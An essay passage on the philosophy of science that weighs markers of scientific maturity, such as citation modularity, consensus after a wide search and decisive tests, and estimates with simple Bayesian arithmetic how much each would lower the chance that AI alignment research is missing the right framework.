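Here e is the share of all citation links that fall inside a group, and a is the share of link ends that belong to it. Suppose a literature has two equally large groups, and 90 percent of links stay within a group. If links were random, 50 percent would, so Q is 0.4. If only 60 percent stay within a group, Q falls to 0.1. Shwed and Bearman found that such divisions became less important as scientists reached a consensus, for example that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't.

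*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three patterns. Climate researchers settled questions quickly and moved on to new ones. Smoking researchers in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat because scientists were answering irrelevant criticism from outside. The paper was a reply to *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, 2012), which objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats every citation as friendly and a lack of citations as disagreement. Shwed and Bearman answered that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which they had designed the method to avoid.

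Other results suggest that the critics had a point:

- Smoking research looked highly contested in the 1970s. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, this came from scientists who were trying to develop a safer cigarette.
- *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found that modularity in two HIV/AIDS journals generally rose between 1988 and 2008, although the field advanced rapidly. It dropped sharply when the journals began to label articles by discipline.
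- Modularity in research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4, as *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports. This suggests that the literature had consolidated, but researchers can share a measure without having a correct theory behind it.
- The score depends on technical choices. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026), modularity for a single network ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, depending on the citation threshold.

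The measure would be especially hard to interpret for alignment, because someone who works on debate has little reason to cite agent foundations even if she agrees with all of it. A divided citation network could therefore reflect a division of labour rather than disagreement. A falling score would be weak evidence of consensus, and even weaker evidence that the frameworks under consideration include the right one.

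### Agreement after a narrow search

Scientists may also agree because few of them are looking for alternatives. Stanford blames this on scientists' dependence on colleagues for jobs and grants, and on the growth of large projects, which have kept young scientists under the direction of senior ones for longer.

Stanford's figures come from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The median age at which a researcher with a PhD won a first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. People under 40 received more than half of competitive awards in 1980 and less than 17 percent in 2003. Stanford also cites a survey at a Texas cancer centre in which 31.4 percent of trainees said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis when their data didn't support it. He adds that in Kevin Zollman's models of idealized scientific communities, sharing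 information faster leads to faster agreement but makes premature agreement on a worse theory more likely.

This evidence is indirect, because the older age of grant winners may partly reflect longer training, and a trainee under pressure may still have original ideas. But Stanford's argument can weaken consensus as a marker of maturity even without proof that conservatism hides good theories. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the right framework is missing from experts' list, and a 30 percent chance that they reach near-unanimity if it is on the list. In a field that searches widely, they might have a 10 percent chance of reaching near-unanimity if the framework is missing. Near-unanimity would then lower the probability that it is missing from 40 to 18 percent. If a narrow search raises that 10 percent to 25, near-unanimity lowers the probability only to 36 percent.

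Answering Stanford therefore requires looking at how a field searches for theories, as well as how far its researchers agree. Ruhmkorff suggests checking whether a field funds views outside the mainstream. Alignment does moderately well on this, since several small frameworks still have active researchers, and much of the discussion happens on public forums, where nobody needs a grant or a referee's approval. But researchers usually need a company's permission to test an idea on the largest models.

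### How far a marker could lower the figure

A second objection, which applies to every marker, is that historians already know which theories lasted and can pick whatever features those theories shared. Suppose we compare two fields with lasting theories, heredity and geology, with two that lack them, psychology and deep learning theory. A marker unrelated to success, and equally likely to be present or absent in each field, would be present in the first two and absent from the last two by luck 1 time in 16. With six independent markers of this kind, there is a 32 percent chance that at least one fits this pattern. With twenty, the chance is 72 percent.

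We can partly answer this objection by limiting how much a perfect match counts. With a flat prior, a marker present in both successful fields and absent from the other two has an estimated frequency of 3/4 in the first group and 1/4 in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Since we chose the markers in hindsight, a ratio of 2 seems a fair maximum for any marker. The next table gives rough judgements of how much each marker would count if alignment fully met it.

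| Marker | Ratio | A 40% chance of a missing framework falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Several precise, successful predictions | 2 | 25% |
| Near-unanimity after a wide search | 2 | 25% |
| A model solution that rival schools accept | 1.5 | 31% |
| Agreement between independent methods | 1.5 | 31% |
| A core that gains support through each change | 1.5 | 31% |
| Decisive tests between known rivals | 1.2 | 36% |

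Decisive tests rank last because a missing theory can survive them along with the winner.

Multiplying all six ratios would reduce the 40 percent estimate for a worked-out framework to about 4 percent, but the markers are not independent. For example, the magnetic stripes on the seafloor were a successful prediction, a decisive test and a point of agreement between methods. If alignment met every marker, a combined ratio of about 4 would be more reasonable. That would lower the estimate for a worked-out framework to 14 percent and the estimate for a broad approach from 8 to 2 percent.

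As of 2026, alignment fully shows none of the six signs of maturity. Its sharper tests on small models and its one long-standing prediction might justify a ratio of 1.2, which would lower the estimate from 40 percent to 36. The missing signs don't justify raising the estimate, because it is already based on fields that mostly lacked them when their leading theories fell.
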